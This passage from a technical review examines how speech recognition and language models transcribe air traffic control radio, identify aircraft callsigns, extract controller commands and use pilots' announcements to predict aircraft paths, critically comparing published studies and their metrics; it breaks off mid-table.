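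These yes-or-no scores look better than they would in use. The first model accepted about 14% of the wrong callsigns. At that rate, it would accept about four wrong ones per transmission from a list of 29 aircraft, and the system would still have to choose among the accepted callsigns. The wrong callsigns in the test were also not chosen to sound like the right ones. Of the 366 callsigns in the evaluation recordings, 133 did not appear in the training data, so the model could not have memorised them all.

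### Two similar callsigns

Shortening a callsign can remove the characters that distinguish two aircraft. The FAA gives Cessna 6132F and Cessna 1622F as examples of confusable callsigns. They are three character edits apart in full, but only one apart when shortened to "32F" and "22F".

Lutz and colleagues describe a tie between two airliners, in which the system extracts AAL266 and the list contains AAL2766 and AAL2866, each one digit longer. A transcript such as "American two sixty-six descending to four thousand" would produce this tie. Software that always takes the nearest entry would choose between the two arbitrarily, perhaps by their order in the list. Without other evidence, it should return "unknown".

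The sound may favour one of them. Suppose it makes AAL2766 twice as likely as AAL2866, a probability of 67%. Whether that is enough depends on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that the best candidate is right, C₁ the cost of naming the wrong aircraft and C₂ the cost of answering "unknown". The system should answer "unknown" when

(1 − p) × C₁ > C₂, or p < 1 − C₂ / C₁

If naming the wrong aircraft is ten times as costly as answering "unknown", p must be at least 90%, so 67% is too low.

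ADS-B can supply more evidence. If AAL2866 is flying level at 3,000 feet, it can't be descending to 4,000, which leaves AAL2766. But a flight called AAL266, which would match the transcript exactly, could still be missing from the list. Near Los Angeles almost every airliner broadcasts ADS-B, so the system could reasonably choose AAL2766. Where many aircraft don't broadcast, it should still return "unknown".

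The controller's preceding instruction also suggests which aircraft is replying, but it is riskier to rely on. If the controller has just told AAL2766 to descend, the reply probably came from AAL2766, and software that only keeps a log could use this. However, pilots sometimes answer calls meant for an aircraft with a similar callsign. Software that checks readbacks would miss this mistake if it assumed the right aircraft had replied, so it should identify the speaker without that assumption.

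### Aircraft missing from the list

Any list of nearby aircraft may be incomplete, because an aircraft may have no ADS-B or no receiver may pick up its broadcasts. The ATCO2 project takes its lists from the OpenSky Network, which relies on volunteers' receivers (Zuluaga-Gomez et al.).

When the speaker's aircraft is missing from the list, using the list can make the result worse. In one successful correction in the 2022 study, the system used the list to change the recogniser's output from "wizz air four one six" to "iceair four one six", the flight that was speaking. If Wizz Air 416 had been speaking but was missing from the list, the same correction would have replaced the right callsign with the wrong one.

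Whenever the software in that study found a callsign in the transcript, it chose the closest callsign on the list. This sometimes made a correct callsign wrong. With human transcripts of the LiveATC recordings, adding the list lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 89.3%, a difference of only two or three transmissions.

A system can avoid some wrong matches by rejecting any that is too far from the spoken name, or only slightly closer than the next one. But if a pilot says only "Skyhawk" and the list has one Skyhawk, the match will look perfect even if a second Skyhawk without ADS-B made the call. The system would need an estimate of how many local aircraft don't broadcast ADS-B, and should return "unknown" if such aircraft are common and nothing else in the call, such as a reported position, supports the match.

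Sangeetha and colleagues let their system answer "Unknown" but don't report how often it did so correctly. Researchers could test this directly by deleting the speaker's aircraft from the list for each recording and counting how often the system still named an aircraft.

### Two speakers in one recording

Pilots often reply so quickly that the detector puts an instruction and its readback in the same recording. *BERTraffic* (Zuluaga-Gomez, Sarfjoo and colleagues, 2021) describes a test set from Vienna in which this or a similar failure affected about 38% of recordings.

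If a transcript joins a controller's instruction to the pilot's readback and both name the same aircraft, the system may still identify the aircraft but can't tell the instruction from the readback. The problem is worse when the controller calls a different aircraft right after a pilot's reply. The transcript could then contain "lufthansa seven eight two swiss two six eight nine" between two different altitudes. Unless the system finds the boundary between the callsigns, it may give either aircraft the other's altitude.

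*BERTraffic* finds the boundary from the words, by labelling each one as the pilot's or the controller's. The researchers compared it with a standard program that separates voices by their sound. On recordings with more than one transmission, the table gives the errors as a percentage of speaking time:

| Method | Vienna | Czech recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Voices | 10.3% | 14.4% |
| Words, automatic transcript | 9.5% | 6.9% |
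| Words, human transcript | 8.9% | 5.8% |

Automatic transcripts did little harm here, whereas Khalil and colleagues found that performance collapsed with them on ATCO2. This is probably because the WER here was only 13 to 14%, about half the rate on ATCO2. With worse transcripts, the voices may be more useful than the text.

When a pilot gives no callsign, recognising the voice from an earlier call could also help identify the aircraft. Khalil and colleagues grouped pilots' transmissions by voice and put 70% in the right group on LDC-ATCC, but only 50% on the noisier ATCO2. They had to treat each callsign as one speaker, although two pilots in the same cockpit may take turns on the radio. At this accuracy, a familiar voice can support a match that the callsign or position already suggests, but it can't identify an aircraft alone.

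## From words to instructions and intentions

Once a system has transcribed a transmission and identified the aircraft, it must work out what the speaker wants to happen. Controllers phrase the same instruction in many ways. Kleinert, Helmke and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Interpretation of Air Traffic Control Communication*, list six ways of telling Lufthansa flight 3ER to turn left to heading 220, including "echo romeo turn left two two zero degrees" and "lufthansa three echo romeo heading left of two twenty". All six should give the same output. But when a controller tells an easyJet flight "passing nine zero i can give you a turn north", the output should contain no turn, because the controller is only offering one for after the aircraft passes flight level 90.

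### What counts as intent

A controller's command has a type, such as descend, and usually a value, such as flight level 80. It may also have a condition that limits when or for how long it applies.

The system must also distinguish between pilots' requests, reports and readbacks. A pilot who says "requesting flight level one two zero" is asking for a clearance, so conflict prediction software should not assume that the aircraft will go to that level. A pilot may say "descending flight level two five zero" either to read back a new instruction or to report a descent already under way, so the system can't tell which from the words alone.

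On a CTAF, one intent label per call can be enough, as in Sangeetha and colleagues' system for predicting flight paths. Choosing a label from a short list is easier than filling in every field. But a label such as "landing on runway 8" leaves out any condition, such as the pilot's plan to let another aircraft land first.

### The European annotation scheme

More than 20 European organisations have agreed on a basic scheme for writing down commands, so that researchers can compare the output of different programs. The scheme now has over 100 command types, according to Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2025) in *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Control*. Its developers have passed the scheme to two working groups at EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment.

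Each instruction has a callsign, a command and, if needed, conditions. The command has a type and may have values, a unit and a qualifier, such as LEFT or OR_BELOW. Kleinert and colleagues give an example in which a controller limits the speed of an arriving British Airways flight:

| Words | Field | Annotation |
|---|---|---|
| "speed bird six nine six victor" | Callsign | BAW696V |
| "keep speed" | Type | MAINTAIN SPEED |
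| "one six zero" | Value | 160 |
| "knots" | Unit | kt |
| "until four miles final" | Condition | UNTIL 4 NM FINAL |

The crew should hold 160 knots until the aircraft is 4 nautical miles from the runway. One further field marks the speaker as a pilot, and another marks the command as a request or a report. If both are empty, the speaker is a controller.

Conditions and instructions that involve other aircraft are harder to parse. Helmke and colleagues give the example "at november seven give way to lufthansa seven three from right to left", which becomes GIVE_WAY (DLH B737) RIGHT WHEN AT N7. Here "seven three" means a Boeing 737, but a program that mistook "lufthansa seven three" for a callsign could assign the instruction to the wrong aircraft. The labelling rules that Chang and colleagues use therefore allow only one callsign per transmission, that of the aircraft the controller is addressing,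 and put any others in a separate "traffic" field.

The same distinction matters for an instruction such as "after the landing traffic, line up runway two seven", where the landing aircraft is part of the condition. If the software drops the condition, its output has the waiting aircraft entering the runway in front of the one that is landing. The parser in *Multimodal Deep Learning for ATCO Command Lifecycle Modeling and Workload Prediction* avoids the problem by leaving out all compound and conditional commands, which is acceptable for building a dataset but not for live use.

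The European scheme also has a CORRECTION type. If a controller says "descend flight level eight zero, correction, nine zero", software that ignores the word "correction" might output flight level 80, which the controller has just withdrawn.

Every scheme loses some information, even from a perfect transcript. Helmke and colleagues measured this loss for traffic on the ground by comparing the European scheme with a US one. They wrote 1,037 European transmissions in the US format, turned the result back into words, and checked how many of the original European commands they could still extract. They did the reverse with 1,016 US transmissions. The US format lost 1.2% of the European command types, and the European format lost 2.6% of the US ones. When they also counted values, qualifiers and conditions, the losses were 2.5% and 4.6%.

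These figures are low partly because Helmke and colleagues excluded some types of commands, such as the 310 European commands to push back from the gate or continue taxiing, which the US format often could not represent. They did include 20 corrections, but the conversion lost all of them because the US format has no type for corrections. The European format, in turn, has no equivalent of "monitor", which tells a pilot to switch to a new frequency and wait there. Software that recorded "monitor" as "contact" would wrongly predict that the pilot will call on the new frequency.

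### Hand-written rules

Kleinert and colleagues extract commands with hand-written rules. Their program first looks for a callsign from the list of aircraft in the area. It then looks for keywords such as "heading" or "descend" and takes the values, units and qualifiers that go with them. Next, it searches the leftover words for partial commands and further callsigns. Finally, it tries to interpret any remaining numbers.

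In one example, a pilot reads back "one hundred left heading one two zero speed bird five zero two papa". The program finds the callsign BAW502P and the command HEADING 120 LEFT, which leaves "one hundred" unexplained. That is too low for a speed or an altitude in feet, but it could be a flight level or another heading. The program checks what the controller last told this flight. If the controller had ordered a descent to flight level 100, the number is a flight level. If both meanings are still possible, the program outputs nothing for the number.

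The program takes this last step only for pilots, because controllers rarely give a command as a bare number and often mention numbers in other information. To score the results, Kleinert and colleagues treat each command as a single unit, which must be entirely right:

Recognition rate = correct commands / commands given

Error rate = (wrong commands + extra commands) / commands given

Rejection rate = missed commands / commands given

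On 1,216 commands from London airspace, the recognition rate was 95.6%, the error rate 0.6% and the rejection rate 3.8%. The rule for bare numbers raised the recognition rate for pilots by about 3 percentage points in each of two sectors without adding errors. Removing the callsign list had a much larger effect, lowering the recognition rate to 76.5% and raising the error rate to 12.5%, because a command with the wrong callsign counts as an error.

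Rule-based extraction is easy to check because the program marks each word with the field it belongs to, or as unknown, so a person can see which words produced a heading. The format can also record the recogniser's confidence in each word and any alternatives, such as "papa" at 0.85 and "tango" at 0.6.

Rules for extracting instructions can fail on correct transcripts when the wording is unexpected. Helmke and colleagues found that "taxi via charlie cross runway one nine left" was often interpreted as an instruction to taxi to runway 19L. "Kilo's now current", which means that version K of the airport's recorded information is in force, was interpreted as a clearance to use taxiway Kilo. A developer can trace such a mistake to a particular rule and correct it, but controllers will keep using new phrases that the rules don't cover.

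### Why meaning can survive many word errors

Rules also work better on damaged transcripts than the word error rate (WER) suggests. Helmke, Shetty and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Speech Recognition And Understanding Performance in Air Traffic Control Domain*, extracted commands from controllers' speech at Prague and Vienna, using transcripts of varying quality. If every word of a command had to be right, and errors fell at random, the recognition rate would be about

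(1 − WER)ⁿ

where n is the number of words in a command, on average 7.0 at Prague and 5.6 at Vienna. The actual rates were much higher:

| Recordings | WER | Expected recognition rate | Actual recognition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prague | 0% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Prague | 2.3% | 85% | 96.5% |
| Prague | 2.8% | 82% | 96.6% |
| Prague | 13.5% | 36% | 76.8% |
| Vienna | 0% | 100% | 94.8% |
| Vienna | 5.1% | 75% | 89.9% |
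| Vienna | 6.7% | 68% | 88.6% |
| Vienna | 9.5% | 57% | 82.7% |

One reason is that many words, such as "now" or a greeting, add nothing to the command. The system can also use the callsign list to correct a misrecognized callsign. Errors also probably cluster in bad transmissions, as they did at Daytona Beach.

In one example, the controller said "you will be following a heavy triple seven speed now two fifty or below". The recogniser wrote "level four one heavy triple seven speed now two fifty". The WER was 50%, and the program could not classify seven of the transcript's ten words, but it still extracted a speed of 250. Because the transcript omitted "or below", the program extracted an exact speed instead of an upper limit.

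A single wrong word can prevent a command from being extracted correctly if the rest of the transmission doesn't indicate what the word should be. Two of the Prague transcripts had almost the same WER and overall recognition rate. But with the slightly worse transcript, the recognition rate for descents rose from 98.3% to 99.0%, while the rate for DIRECT_TO, which sends an aircraft to a named point, fell from 95.1% to 87.8%. Many of these points have invented names, such as DORYY, which a recogniser can easily replace with something else, and the rest of the sentence rarely shows which point the controller meant.

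Transcription errors may make pilots' commands harder to recognise than controllers'. In one set of London recordings with a WER of 11.8%, the program recognised only 69.1% of pilots' commands, a smaller share than for Prague controllers, whose WER was higher at 13.5%. This is probably because pilots often leave out keywords and read back only the numbers, so the program has fewer other words to rely on when it gets one wrong.

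Helmke and colleagues suggest using the share of unknown words to flag transcripts that may be wrong. For the London pilots, this share correlated at −0.85 with the recognition rate, but the link was much weaker for controllers. Even for pilots it is a rough guide. One set of recordings had a higher share of unknown words than another (10.1% against 8.9%) but also a higher recognition rate (89.1% against 84.2%). The check would also miss a wrong digit, such as "flight level nine zero" for "flight level eight zero", because neither phrase contains an unknown word.

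### Taggers and language models

Researchers can train a model on labelled transcripts instead of writing rules. The model tags each word as part of a callsign, a command, a value or none of these. *Speech and Natural Language Processing Technologies for Pseudo-Pilot Simulator* (2022) describes a version of BERT trained on about 3,000 sentences (roughly three hours of speech) from ATCO2. Its F1 scores were 0.97 for callsigns, 0.82 for commands and 0.87 for values. Commands were hardest to tag, probably because their wording varies more than that of numbers and callsigns.

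A tagger can learn to handle phrasing that no rule covers, and it may tag a slightly garbled word correctly from the words around it. Each tag is attached to particular words, so a person can check it. But other software must then turn the tags into an instruction. If a controller gives both an altitude and a speed, for example, that software must match each value to its command and convert the words to numbers.

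A large language model can do all of this at once. It may also infer a missing word, such as "descend" before a flight level when the aircraft is above that level. This helps when the guess is right, but the model can also add a command that nobody gave. If it outputs only the finished instruction, a person can't tell which parts came from the transcript.

*ASTRA*, the training simulator, combines rules with a language model. Keywords such as "climb" first narrow down the possible command types, and the language model then fills in the values, conditions and other details. This limits hallucination, but if the recogniser gets the keyword wrong, the right command type may not be among the model's options.

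### Chung's speech language model

Chung's model takes audio as input and writes a transcript with the speakers' roles. It then adds tags for callsigns, commands and values in response to a second prompt. The system is therefore still a cascade, although one model performs both steps. Each step takes about 0.8 seconds.

Chung measured the model's WER of 16.70% and role accuracy of 96.60% on Czech recordings, but tested extraction on 56 transmissions from ATCO2 that the model had not seen in training. This test appears to have used written transcripts, in which case the scores don't include the effect of recognition errors:

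| Field | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callsign | 0.938 | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.997 |
| Command | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.667 | 0.976 |
| Value | 0.664 | 0.684 | 0.674 | 0.990 |

All fields were right in 21 of the 56 transmissions, or 37.5%. With so few samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 51%.

Chung argues that inconsistent labels in the test data explain most of the shortfall. Two of the mismatches between the labels and the model's output would matter little in use. In one, the label was "at one four knots", and the model lost credit for leaving out "at". In the other, the annotators put "passing" with the command "report", while the model put it with the altitude.

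A third example is less clear. The annotators marked "runway one four three" and then "four degrees" for the wind, but no runway is numbered 143. The model labeled the runway as 14, which is more sensible, but that leaves "three four degrees" for the wind direction, which should have three digits. The transcript is probably missing a digit, so neither version gives a usable wind direction.

The examples show that strict scoring makes the model look worse than it is, but not by how much, because Chung doesn't say how many of the 35 imperfect transmissions have this kind of problem. The BERT tagger scored much higher on commands and values with labels from the same corpus, which suggests that the labels are consistent enough for a model to learn. The comparison is not exact, because that tagger had about six times as many training examples and the two studies may have scored partial matches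 differently.

Chung's model also reproduced its training labels almost perfectly. If those labels are as inconsistent as the test labels, the model must have memorised many of them, which would itself lower its scores on new transmissions. A second annotator could help settle the question by labelling the same 56 transmissions. If the two annotators agreed no more often than the model's labels match the first annotator's, the labels would be the main problem.

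### From sound straight to a label

Software can also skip the transcript and classify the sound directly. *Combining Textual and Spectral Features for Robust Classification of Pilot Communications* (Tanvir, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with classifying transcripts. The researchers wanted an inexpensive way to count takeoffs and landings, since most US airports have no controllers to do this.

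Researchers recorded more than 68 hours of radio over three months at a non-towered airport in Nebraska and divided it into 2,489 clips. Three licensed pilots labelled each clip as "landing" or "takeoff" and noted the aircraft's position and callsign. The researchers excluded unclear clips and settled disagreements between the pilots by majority vote.

For the text route, software subtracted an estimate of the background noise, and Google's general-purpose speech recogniser transcribed the result. The software then gave each word in a call a weight:

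Weight = occurrences in the call × log(number of calls / number of calls containing the word)

A word that appears in nearly every call, as "runway" might, gets a weight close to zero, while a rarer word such as "departing" gets a higher one. Several kinds of classifier then learned which weights go with each label.

For the sound route, the researchers cut or padded each clip to 3 seconds and turned it into a spectrogram with 128 frequency bands and 130 time steps. A convolutional neural network (CNN), a type often used to recognise images, learned to classify these spectrograms. To make the models more robust, the researchers also trained them on clips that had been sped up by 10%, mixed with noise or shifted in time, but left the test clips unchanged. The CNN was among the models that gained most from the altered clips.

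| Input | Classifier | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | LSTM, a neural network for sequences | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Text | Gradient boosting, a set of decision trees | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Text | Combined vote of several classifiers | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Spectrogram | Gradient boosting | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Spectrogram | CNN | 0.93 | 0.91 |

On a test set of about 500 clips, the spectrogram-based CNN would make about 35 mistakes, compared with about 70 for the best text classifier.

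The text route was weak, so this result doesn't show that transcription is the wrong approach. The recogniser was unadapted, and the noise removal may have added errors. The software also estimated the noise from the start of each clip, when the pilot may already have been talking. Tanvir and colleagues did not test an adapted recogniser or human transcripts, either of which might have closed the gap.

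The task was also much simpler than extracting an instruction, because the classifier assigns one of two labels and does not identify the runway or callsign. An arriving pilot who follows the FAA's advice makes five calls, so a program that counts landings would have to identify which calls came from the same aircraft. The labels are not always obvious. Tanvir and colleagues list "Turning crosswind for runway 12" as a landing, although an aircraft on the crosswind leg has usually just taken off.

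It is also unclear what the CNN learned. A CTAF call normally begins with the airport's name and the callsign, which can easily take 3 seconds. If the software kept the beginning of each clip, it often cut off the words stating the pilot's intention. The CNN may have relied partly on other cues, such as engine noise, which is louder at takeoff power, or the voices of local pilots who appear in both the training and test clips.

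Such cues could still help count takeoffs, and they may remain when the words are unintelligible. But the CNN outputs only a label and a probability, so anyone who doubts the label has to listen to the recording. Testing the CNN at another airport, with pilots who were not in its training data, would show how much it depends on local voices and sounds.

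## Using pilots' announcements at airports without a tower

An aircraft on the downwind leg may be about to turn towards the runway or carry on and leave the area. Its track looks the same in both cases until it turns, but the pilot has often said on the radio what they intend to do. An autonomous aircraft that could interpret the call would be able to calculate sooner how much room to leave.

Sangeetha and colleagues built a system for this purpose at Georgia Tech and presented it at ICRA 2026, a large robotics conference. It transcribes each call, identifies the aircraft and chooses an intent label. It then combines the label with the last 11 seconds of the aircraft's track to predict where the aircraft will be 120 seconds later.

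### From a radio call to a label

The system uses two general-purpose models without retraining them. OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe turns the audio into text, and Google's language model Gemma 3 27B identifies the speaker and picks the label. Recognisers adapted to air traffic control did poorly on CTAF calls, which Sangeetha and colleagues attribute to their being trained on speech from controllers and airline pilots. The team therefore gives the general models written context about the airport instead.

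Part of this context is the same for every call: the airport's name, the runway numbers, common CTAF terms and 50 example calls that people have labelled with the right intent. The rest is the live list of nearby aircraft, which helps the system identify the speaker.

The formula for the label is

ℓ = LLM(STT(r(tᵣ)) | c) ∈ I

Here r(tᵣ) is the aircraft's most recent call, made at time tᵣ, and STT is the speech-to-text model that transcribes it. The language model, LLM, takes the transcript and the context c and returns a label ℓ from the fixed list I.

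The list has five labels for each end of the runway, covering taking off, landing, and entering the crosswind, downwind or base leg. Four more labels cover leaving the pattern to the north, east, south or west. The last two are "insufficient information" and "other intent", which mostly covers movements on the ground. Pittsburgh-Butler, where the test recordings come from, has one runway, so there are 16 labels.

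### The test on 250 calls

Sangeetha and colleagues compared the system's output with human transcripts and labels for 250 calls from the TartanAviation dataset:

| Measure | With context | Without context |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 33.97% | 60.55% |
| Speaker identified correctly | 94.8% | 63.6% |
| Intent labelled correctly | 82.8% | 32.8% |

A call is useful for prediction only if the system correctly identifies both the speaker and the intent. If the two kinds of error were independent, the system would do this for about 78% of calls (0.948 × 0.828).

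The system got the speaker, the intent or both wrong in about one call in five. Of the 250 calls, it got the speaker wrong in 13 and the intent wrong in 43. If no call had both errors, 194 calls were entirely right (77.6%). If all 13 speaker errors fell on calls that also had the wrong intent, 207 were entirely right (82.8%). Speaker and intent errors are probably not independent, because bad audio can cause both, but this makes little difference to the total.

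The context clearly helped, but the comparison removes all of it at once, so it doesn't show which part mattered most. The list of aircraft obviously helps identify speakers. For intent, the 50 examples may matter more, since they show the model how the researchers use each label.

As with controllers' commands at Prague and Vienna, the transcripts often preserved the meaning even though the system got a third of the words wrong. Some of the 43 wrong labels may still come from transcription errors. Giving Gemma the human transcripts of the same calls would show how many.

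The sample also has only 250 calls, so the 95% confidence interval for the intent score runs from about 78% to 87%. It is probably somewhat easier than live radio, because the dataset's loudness filter had already removed some faint recordings.

### Predicting a position two minutes ahead

At 90 knots, an aircraft flies about 0.5 km in the 11 seconds the system observes and 5.6 km in the 120 seconds it has to predict. The aircraft may turn twice during those 120 seconds.

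One part of the network condenses the 11-second track into 256 numbers, and another represents the label as 64 numbers learned during training. A third part combines the two and estimates how likely the aircraft is to be at each point in the air 120 seconds later.

This estimate is a mixture of 15 Gaussians. Each Gaussian is like a cloud of probability that is densest at its centre. The network predicts each cloud's centre, its width along each of three axes and its share of the total probability. For an aircraft on the downwind leg, one cloud might lie on the base leg with 70% of the probability, and another several kilometres away, on the path of a departing aircraft, with 20%. A single average position could lie between the two, where the aircraft is unlikely to go.

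During training, the network adjusts the clouds to give a high probability to the positions aircraft actually reached. For example, it can learn that the label "landing on runway 8" should move most of the probability to the clouds near the approach to that runway.

The network processes each aircraft separately, although pilots adjust to one another. Sangeetha and colleagues assume that the calls already reflect these adjustments, because pilots know about the other traffic when they call.

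### Scoring the best of ten guesses

To score a prediction, the software draws ten guesses from the mixture and keeps only the closest one:

Error = average over aircraft of min(d₁, d₂, …, d₁₀)

where d₁ to d₁₀ are the distances between the ten guesses and the place where the aircraft actually went. Researchers call this the final displacement error.

This score makes the predictions look much more accurate than the error of a single guess would. Suppose each guess independently has a 20% chance of landing within 0.5 km of the true position. The chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An autonomous aircraft could not tell in flight which guess was closest, because it would need to know where the other aircraft was going.

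The score is still useful for checking whether the guesses cover what might happen. *GooDFlight* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says that it reflects the upper bound of a model's performance, and points out that straight-line predictions that fan out over a wide enough angle can beat neural networks on it.

Sangeetha and colleagues compared their system with TrajAirNet, which Patrikar, Moon and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Predicting Like A Pilot*. TrajAirNet uses the recent tracks of all nearby aircraft and the wind, but no radio. Its developers noted that pilots also use radio to predict what others will do. On a week of June data from Pittsburgh-Butler with complete audio, the errors were:

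| System | Mean | Best quarter of predictions | Worst quarter of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAirNet | 1.390 km | Below 0.860 km | Above 1.731 km |
| Georgia Tech system | 0.486 km | Below 0.160 km | Above 0.578 km |

The mean error was 65% lower with the new system. When Georgia Tech publicised the work, it gave rounder figures, a fall from nearly a kilometre to about 400 metres, and AVweb's *Autonomous Aircraft Tune In To CTAF* repeated them. Both figures are lower than the errors in the published test.

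### How much the radio contributes

The two systems differ in more than their use of radio, so this comparison can't show how much the calls helped. Sangeetha and colleagues therefore retrained their own network without the labels. The error rose by 0.598 km, which would bring the mean to about 1.084 km.

Another test used the same trained network but shuffled the labels among the aircraft. This raised the mean by only 0.163 km, to about 0.649 km.

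These results are hard to reconcile. A network that relies heavily on labels should do badly when the labels are wrong, but this one seems to have done much better with shuffled labels than the retrained network did without labels.

One possible reason is that the two increases use different error measures. Sangeetha and colleagues describe the 0.163 km as an increase in the best-of-ten error but the 0.598 km as an increase in "sampled" error. If the sampled error doesn't use the best of ten guesses, the 0.598 km can't meaningfully be added to 0.486 km.

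If a few labels are very common, the shuffling may also have given many aircraft their correct label back by chance. Even with a wrong label, one of the ten guesses may follow the track and end up close to the true position.

The retraining may also have gone badly. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is narrow, from 0.591 to 0.604 km, but it probably describes variation between predictions and not between training runs. As with the synthetic speech at Daytona Beach, repeating the training could change the result considerably.

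The labels seem to carry some information, since shuffling them made the predictions worse. Both versions of the network became less accurate when predicting further ahead, but the one without labels got worse faster, which also supports this. A longer track did not improve the predictions.

The system uses a call for up to 10 minutes, and its error grew surprisingly little as calls got older. Sangeetha and colleagues take this as a sign that radio calls express lasting intentions. But an aircraft that announced its entry to the downwind leg 10 minutes ago has often landed or started another circuit. The network may be using old labels mainly to learn which end of the runway is in use, which changes only when the wind does. If most traffic used the same end that week, this could also help explain why shuffling the labels did so little harm.

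### Predictors without radio

Two systems that use no radio have reported lower errors than the Georgia Tech system on shared data. The table covers two weeks at Pittsburgh-Butler for which audio is also available:

| System | Radio | Length of track | Guesses | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAirNet | No | 11 s | 5 | 1.63 km | 1.72 km |
| Georgia Tech system | Yes | 11 s | 10 | 0.71 km | 0.69 km |
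| ASCENT | No | 11 s | 5 | 0.62 km | 0.59 km |
| GooDFlight | No | 40 s | 20 | 0.40 km | 0.48 km |

GooDFlight estimates where an aircraft might be heading from the outcomes of similar past flights, then generates a path for each of the 20 most likely goals. Its score is not directly comparable with the Georgia Tech system's, because GooDFlight had a longer track and twice as many guesses.

Sangeetha and colleagues reply that they mainly wanted to show that radio calls improve prediction. They note that GooDFlight's network is much larger than theirs, and that their labels could be added to a system like it. They could not test this because GooDFlight's code is not public.

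*ASCENT* (Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger, 2026) is a closer comparison because it uses the same 11 seconds of track. It expresses each track relative to the aircraft's own position and heading, so a left turn looks the same wherever it happens, and separately records the aircraft's position relative to the airport. The network then predicts speed, heading and climb angle for several possible manoeuvres and calculates the aircraft's positions from these values.

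ASCENT had only five guesses, which should have made a low error harder to achieve. However, its error was only about 0.1 km lower, and Sangeetha and colleagues used only the parts of the two weeks that have audio, so the test flights were not identical. On TartanAviation's larger collection from the same airport, Prutsch and colleagues report errors of 0.60 and 0.56 km. Both are higher than the Georgia Tech system's 0.486 km, but the flights and the number of guesses again differed.

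ASCENT's results suggest that a better network could account for much of the Georgia Tech system's advantage over TrajAirNet. Radio may still help, because ASCENT might improve further if it also received the labels. Training ASCENT with and without the labels, on the same flights and with the same number of guesses, would be a much better test of what radio adds.

Knowing where an aircraft is going helps. Yang and colleagues cut a very simple network's error from 1.61 to 0.71 km by adding their method of estimating goals. But they got this information from earlier flights rather than from pilots' announcements. On a routine circuit, past traffic may reveal the goal almost as well as the pilot's announcement does.

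Radio should add more when a pilot does something unusual. In one example from Patrikar and colleagues, TrajAirNet correctly predicted that an aircraft would join the pattern but missed that it would first fly a full turn to make room for others. Such a turn doesn't show in the track until it starts, but the pilot might well announce it. The Georgia Tech system has no label for this turn, though, so it would probably classify the call as "other intent" and lose the most useful information. A separate score for unusual flights would show whether radio helps with them, whereas an average over all flights would mostly reflect the few common patterns that most flights follow.

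### From prediction to avoiding a collision

The mean error is 0.486 km, or about 1,600 feet, even though it includes only the best of ten guesses. A quarter of the predictions were off by more than 0.578 km, or about 1,900 feet.

Such a prediction may still show which leg of the pattern an aircraft will be on, since pilots usually fly the downwind leg about half a mile to a mile from the runway. It is not precise enough to plan a path two minutes ahead that passes within a few hundred metres of another aircraft. An autonomous aircraft could avoid every area to which the mixture assigns a significant probability. That would be safer, but if those areas are large, it might have to stay out of much of the pattern. It could also keep updating the prediction as the other aircraft gets closer, which should help because errors are smaller over shorter times.

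The researchers have not yet tested any of this in a closed loop, where the autonomous aircraft acts on its predictions and the other pilots react. Recorded flights can't show those reactions. If the autonomous aircraft slows down to let another one land, a third pilot may change plans, making the prediction for that pilot wrong.

All the results also come from one airport. Sangeetha and colleagues acknowledge this and say the systems they compared theirs with have the same limitation. Adapting the language model to another airport would probably be fairly easy, requiring a new airport name, new runway numbers and perhaps new examples. The predictor would be harder to adapt because it has learned where aircraft fly near the runway at Pittsburgh-Butler.

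Georgia Tech says the team next wants to use the predictions to plan an autonomous aircraft's own movements. The researchers also want the aircraft to announce its intentions on the CTAF. They suggest that a similar system could warn human pilots of a developing conflict.

### A real conflict at Half Moon Bay

Analysing calls after a flight is easier because there is time to check the result. Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues tried this at Half Moon Bay Airport in California in *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026). They used one real recording and a separate set of synthetic scenarios.

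For the real case, Whisper transcribed about half an hour of CTAF audio. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that processes text and images, received the transcript, the weather report, the aircraft's ADS-B data and an aeronautical chart. Its output described an aircraft in the pattern turning towards runway 30 in front of another already on a straight-in approach.

In the transcript, the pilot on the approach said that traffic was turning final in front of them and that they might have to go around. About 18 seconds later, the pilot reported seeing the other aircraft move off to the right, and continued the approach. Darrell and colleagues call the event a near mid-air collision, but according to Gemini's analysis, the warning call prevented one.

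Gemini's explanation of the cause is less convincing. The published transcript gives several calls to one aircraft, under the placeholder callsign N100AB, that cannot all be from the same aircraft:

| Time in recording | Position reported under N100AB |
|---|---|
| 3:44 | 12 miles out |
| 4:10 | 6-mile final |
| 4:43 | 10 miles out |
| 5:49 | 4-mile final |
| 5:55 | 7 miles out |

The aircraft would have had to fly at more than 800 miles per hour to cover 6 miles in 26 seconds, and then turn back. There were almost certainly two aircraft on the approach, one several miles behind the other.

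At 7:40 the pilot in the pattern said they would turn base "after the traffic on short final". Gemini treated this as an unclear remark about the aircraft later involved in the conflict, but that aircraft was still about 3 miles out, too far for short final. The aircraft ahead of it could have been close to the runway. The pilot may have waited for that first aircraft and then turned in front of the second without noticing it. If so, the lesson for the pilot is different, because the problem was a missed aircraft rather than a misjudged speed.

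The researchers, rather than Gemini, may have introduced the mix-up when they replaced the real callsigns with placeholders. But Gemini's explanation mentions only one aircraft on the approach, and the ADS-B tracks should have shown two if both aircraft were broadcasting. A person checking the analysis would need to look at the tracks as well as Gemini's explanation. One recording also can't show how often the method misses conflicts or reports false ones.

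### The synthetic scenarios

To measure error rates, Darrell and colleagues created 100 artificial scenarios. Software selected the aircraft, their movements, the weather and one of 12 types of situation, such as two aircraft on final approach at once. GPT-4o then wrote the radio calls, and people with flying experience checked the results. Six scenarios served as examples for the models. Of the 94 left for testing, 63 were dangerous and 31 were normal.

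The researchers asked six language models to label each scenario "nominal" or "danger". The models received only the transcript and the weather, without the tracks or the chart, so these scores do not apply to the full method used on the real recording. The table shows each model's best result:

| Model | Dangers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
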